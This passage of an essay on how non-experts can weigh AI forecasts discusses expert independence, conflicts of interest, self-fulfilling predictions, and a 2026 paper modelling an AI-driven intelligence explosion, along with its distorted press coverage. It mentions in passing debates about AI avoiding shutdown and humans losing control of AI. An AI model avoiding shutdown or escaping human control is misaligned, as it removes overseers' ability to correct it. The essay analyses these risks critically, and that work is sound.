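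Counting experts works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of this evidence is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

Suppose X is three times as likely to believe H if H is true as if H is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. If Y is equally reliable and worked independently, the ratio for their agreement is 9. If Y believes whatever X believes, the ratio stays at 3. It also stays at 3 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided that Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right. More followers like this would not change the ratio. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would sometimes catch X's mistakes, because Y has other data or has examined X's reasons critically.

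The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice may assume experts' opinions are independent until she has a reason to doubt it. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people in the same field usually share some influences. Goldman seems right about AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they consider the signal stronger because the methods are independent. But survey respondents and traders presumably read the same METR results as the people who build the models, so agreement between the three methods is stronger evidence than any one of them alone, but weaker than three independent confirmations.

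Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts certify people who have mastered their methods and accept their basic facts. In AI, credentials mostly show that someone can build or study AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so the award gives no reason to trust one of them over another. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI may soon speed up its own development dramatically, while LeCun thinks language models will never reach human level.

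A novice can often find out who pays an expert even when she understands nothing else about the dispute. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. (Companies may also have sponsored the more promising drugs, so not all of the difference has to be bias.)

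Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts can judge now. Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. The AI questions that can be checked so far are mostly short-range, and the rival groups did about equally well on them.

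*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that checks of this kind won't reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement. That is probably true if she wants to know who is right about extinction, but the checks can still keep her from counting the same claim several times or treating an award as proof of forecasting skill.

### When the whole cluster is in dispute

Forecasters who disagree also have to decide how far to trust each other. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a *peer's* conclusions the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you would have considered as likely as yourself to be right if the two of you disagreed. Elga considers it absurd to become convinced that you are the better judge just by noticing that you and your peer keep disagreeing, without checking who was right, but this could happen if you favoured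 your own side even slightly.

Elga's view seems to imply that a forecaster at 20% and another at 0.12% should both revise their forecasts a lot. He thinks it rarely implies this in disputes that people care about. Judging whether someone is a peer means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and assessing her on everything else. When two friends get different answers to a sum, they can look at how well each has done sums before. But two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about connected questions, such as whether human beings have souls. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these and so has a reason not to count her as a peer. If they set the connected questions aside too, they have too little left to judge each other by.

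In the dispute about AI risk, concerned forecasters and sceptics disagreed about whether an AI that avoids shutdown would be alarming, how long people would stay in charge, and how much weight long theoretical arguments deserve. If a member of each group rates the other on ten connected questions and judges the other wrong on eight, each will conclude that the other is unreliable, but these ratings contain no information beyond the original disagreement.

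One reply is that the two sides have more neutral ground than Elga's example suggests. The concerned forecasters and the sceptics gave almost the same probability that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant work by 2100. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on eleven points. Both sides can also check forecasts that have resolved. A sceptic who sees that his opponent predicted last year's benchmark scores as well as he did can't reasonably dismiss her as incompetent. He has a reason to think she may have noticed something he missed, even if he doesn't have to treat her as his equal on a question about 2100. Elga's argument is therefore stronger against giving the other side equal weight than against giving it some weight.

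Kelly (2006) argues in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, the mere fact that a peer strongly disagrees does nothing to undermine her view. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could use this reasoning to defend their views, which hardly changed over eight weeks of studying the arguments. An official who has read two summaries can't, because she hasn't examined the evidence thoroughly.

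### Forecasters with a stake

AI companies know more than anyone else about what their newest systems can do, and they also sell those systems. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to measure how much AI research is now done by AI, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. The researchers also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Those institutions would therefore need the companies' data, but Sarma and colleagues expect the companies to hesitate to share it, because competitors and regulators would see it too.

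A company's interests could distort its forecasts in either direction, because predictions of rapid progress attract regulators as well as investors and staff. Field and colleagues found that company researchers were less sceptical about explosive growth than academics. There are at least three possible explanations. Their employers' interests might have influenced the company researchers, people who expect little from AI might not apply for such jobs, or the company researchers might have seen evidence that the academics hadn't. Only the last would give an outsider a reason to move towards the company researchers' view, and interviews can't show which explanation is correct.

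METR, an outside tester, measures AI models itself, so its results are better evidence than a company's own announcement. But OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers have to trust METR's assurance that the approval requirement didn't affect its conclusions.

Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field than about a single expert's bias, because a novice who looks for confirmation from other experts will find it among people with the same bias. He says a field may exclude certain viewpoints and so fail to collect or appreciate some of the evidence, or its researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders because their funding depends on it.

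Funding and participant selection could both bias AI forecasting. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration and helped find its concerned participants, and LEAP attracted disproportionately many people with ties to effective altruism. Reweighting LEAP's responses to correct for this hardly changed its main results, which is reassuring about the answers. But reweighting can't correct for funding's effect on which questions researchers choose to study, because it can't add models that were never built for lack of money.

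Sarma and colleagues think the field relies on too few methods and disciplines. They would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, and they want critics to give the most influential models the same severe testing that climate models get. They also want universities, governments, civil society groups and other institutions to do this testing, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

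None of this shows that the forecasts are wrong. Someone who works for a foundation concerned about AI may have taken the job because she was already worried, and for good reasons. When readers learn who paid for a forecast, it makes sense to see whether someone with different funding has checked it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast more or less accurate. If p is the published probability of an event and f(p) is its real probability once people have heard the forecast, then the forecast is accurate only if

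p = f(p)

Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening without a warning, and every 10 points in the published forecast persuade governments to take precautions that lower the risk by 5 points. If the published forecast is p, the real risk is f(p) = 20% − p/2. A forecaster who publishes 20% lowers the risk to 10%, half her figure. The only accurate forecast is about 13.3%, because publishing it lowers the risk to that same figure. If the disaster doesn't happen, her critics may call the warning a false alarm even though it reduced the risk.

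A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues note that models based on computing power increasingly shape investment in AI. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if investors believe a forecast above 30%, and a 10% chance otherwise. A forecaster who publishes 60% will be right if investors believe her, and so will one who publishes 10%. Further study of the technology couldn't determine which figure is correct, because that depends on which forecaster investors trust.

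A company's forecast about its own products is partly a plan, so the company can directly influence whether it comes true. Releasing a system in the predicted year shows that the company could carry out its plan, but it is weaker evidence that the company understands how fast AI will progress elsewhere.

Some forecasts might do harm because people believe them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could use a sudden acceleration in AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect might lead rivals to threaten or attack it first. The rivals would be acting on a forecast, so the danger exists even if the acceleration never comes.

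Forecasters can reduce these problems by stating which response they assume, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues want a separate forecast for each of several policies. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular decision would change that chance. Forecasts for each policy are harder to make, and nobody can check most of them.

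### Probabilities of extinction as grounds for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor reissued *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2026 because they think such probabilities now influence public debate more than ever and are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They argue that people associate numbers with a tested method, so a guess seems more authoritative when expressed as a percentage, though they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

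Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The most common is to use similar past cases. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which group of drivers it looks at, which is good enough for insurance. In geopolitics it is harder to choose which cases count as similar. The psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests that one could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations in general, or with withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

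Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of busts for a hidden jewel, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust contains it. We can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact in a similar way, because it depends only on physical processes, but there is no comparable theory of AI.

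A forecast that rests only on the forecaster's own judgement will persuade only people who already trust the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think this isn't enough to justify government policy, especially when a policy imposes large burdens that fall mainly on some groups. Their example is restricting the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people who would lose access could reasonably ask for stronger justification than somebody's estimate.

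Their objection is limited to one kind of event and one kind of user. They do not object to academic research on these probabilities, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. They also think it is generally good to put numbers on forecasts, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

The strongest reply is that governments can't avoid using probabilities, as Ezra Karger's defence of a reference set implies. An official who compares only costs and benefits should adopt a safety measure if

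probability of catastrophe > cost / (share of the risk removed × loss from a catastrophe)

Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and would cut the risk of a $100 trillion loss by a tenth. It is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1%, so an official who rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if she never mentions a number. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement, also without past cases or theory to support it, when they say that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion.

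This reply shows that officials have to take a position on the risk, but not that a survey median is a good basis for it. Some policies don't depend on the size of the risk. Stronger defences against cyberattacks, for example, may be worth their cost even if the risk of extinction is zero. When a policy does depend on it, the official needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the threshold, and she can explain publicly which arguments persuaded her. That would meet much of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification, and sceptics could dispute her arguments without offering a probability of their own.

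### Institutions for more than one group

Some institutions try to earn the trust of several groups by involving all of them. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which the British government published. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers kept control of the content. The names listed for the report in Chan and colleagues' references include Hinton, Narayanan, Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who hold very different views on the speed and effects of AI.

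The report describes where experts disagree without averaging their views, and it doesn't recommend particular policies. It treats a slowdown, continued progress at the present rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible through 2030. This wide range makes the report easier for opposed groups to accept, but it also means that almost nothing that happens by 2030 could show it was wrong. The report is therefore much more useful as a common account of the evidence than as a forecast.

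The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its main task is to write an annual summary of the evidence, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. These rules address Goldman's concerns about interests and excluded viewpoints. They don't require the panel to make predictions that anyone could later score, so people may come to trust it even if it has no track record as a forecaster.

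### The September 2026 paper and its readers

Chan and colleagues argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. This could cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which years of progress take months or less, and they want governments to prepare urgently. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They give no probability for such an explosion and acknowledge in their notes that defining one precisely is a task for future work, so nobody can score their main claim yet.

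Its best-known figure comes from a simple model of what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. If A is the quality of AI software, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement in the software adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

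Chan and colleagues use values of 1.40 and 1.01, the averages of another study's estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. The table shows what other values of r imply if β stays the same.

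| Value of r | Time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (highest central estimate) | About 9 months |
| 1.39 (value used in the paper) | About 17 months |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate) | About 31 months |
| 1.1 | About 5 years |
| 1 or less | Never |

The case in the last row is a real possibility, since the 90% ranges for two of the three research areas extend below 1. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was also growing fast. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence about how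 much long training runs would slow progress.

The paper's 22 distinguished signatures count as fewer than 22 independent confirmations of these claims under Goldman's test. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic post that is the source for AI's share of the company's code, so his signature is not separate evidence for that figure. Jeff Clune helped build the automated research system that the paper cites as an early proof of concept. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote the study it relies on for tasks that are hard to automate. Six signatories also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which the paper cites on the risk of losing control. Scientists often cite their own work, though, and the signatories may have examined one another's claims critically.

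The paper also repeats Anthropic's estimate that AI does 26% of the company's research and development, without mentioning that the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Several news articles then repeated the figure, including *“The window for action may close”* (Stan, 2026). A reader who saw it in five places would still have only one source for it, Anthropic.

Stan adds that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, and that Dawn Song, listed in the paper under the University of California, Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Novices can take an expert's interests into account only if they know about them. It is hard to say what those interests imply here. The authors who work for companies are asking governments to consider embedded auditors and limits on how fast capabilities grow. These measures would restrict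 their own employers, which makes the warning more credible, but strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals.

Journalists treated the paper's qualifications very differently. The paper says automated research "could trigger" an explosion. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson 2026, Axios) says that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" one, and only later reports that the paper's authors consider it far from certain. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which relays a *Guardian* article, attributes to the paper the claim that automated research is the most likely source of an explosion. The paper says only that advances in software deserve particular attention in the near term. The Romanian article also usefully reports that LeCun had not taken part, which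 the paper couldn't tell readers.

Some coverage also dropped the qualifications attached to dates. Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that last months. They explain in a note that this extends METR's recent trend, in which the time horizon has doubled about every three months. Stan kept the word "tentative", but in South Korea, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reported as the researchers' own view that AI could automate most such projects within two years.

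The 17-month calculation begins when AI does all AI research, which hasn't happened. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) said that progress would be ten times as fast in about a year and a half if nothing held it back, so a reader could easily count from today. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, put the five weeks in the headline and explained in the article that they depend on full automation and continued high returns to research. The paper describes extinction as the extreme end of a range of outcomes that might follow if people lost control of AI. The headline of 최's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (2026) amounts to "an intelligence explosion means human extinction", though the article says this would be the extreme case.

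Researchers simplify their own work as well. The web summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* tells policymakers that preliminary evidence suggests AI could overcome obstacles "such as diminishing returns to research labor and hard-to-automate tasks". The paper finds the evidence most favourable to an explosion on these two obstacles. The summary doesn't mention the mixed evidence on computing power, and many officials will read only the summary. The title of the AI Futures Project's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites in full, ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But the update's forecast gave AI that beats top experts at virtually everything a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.
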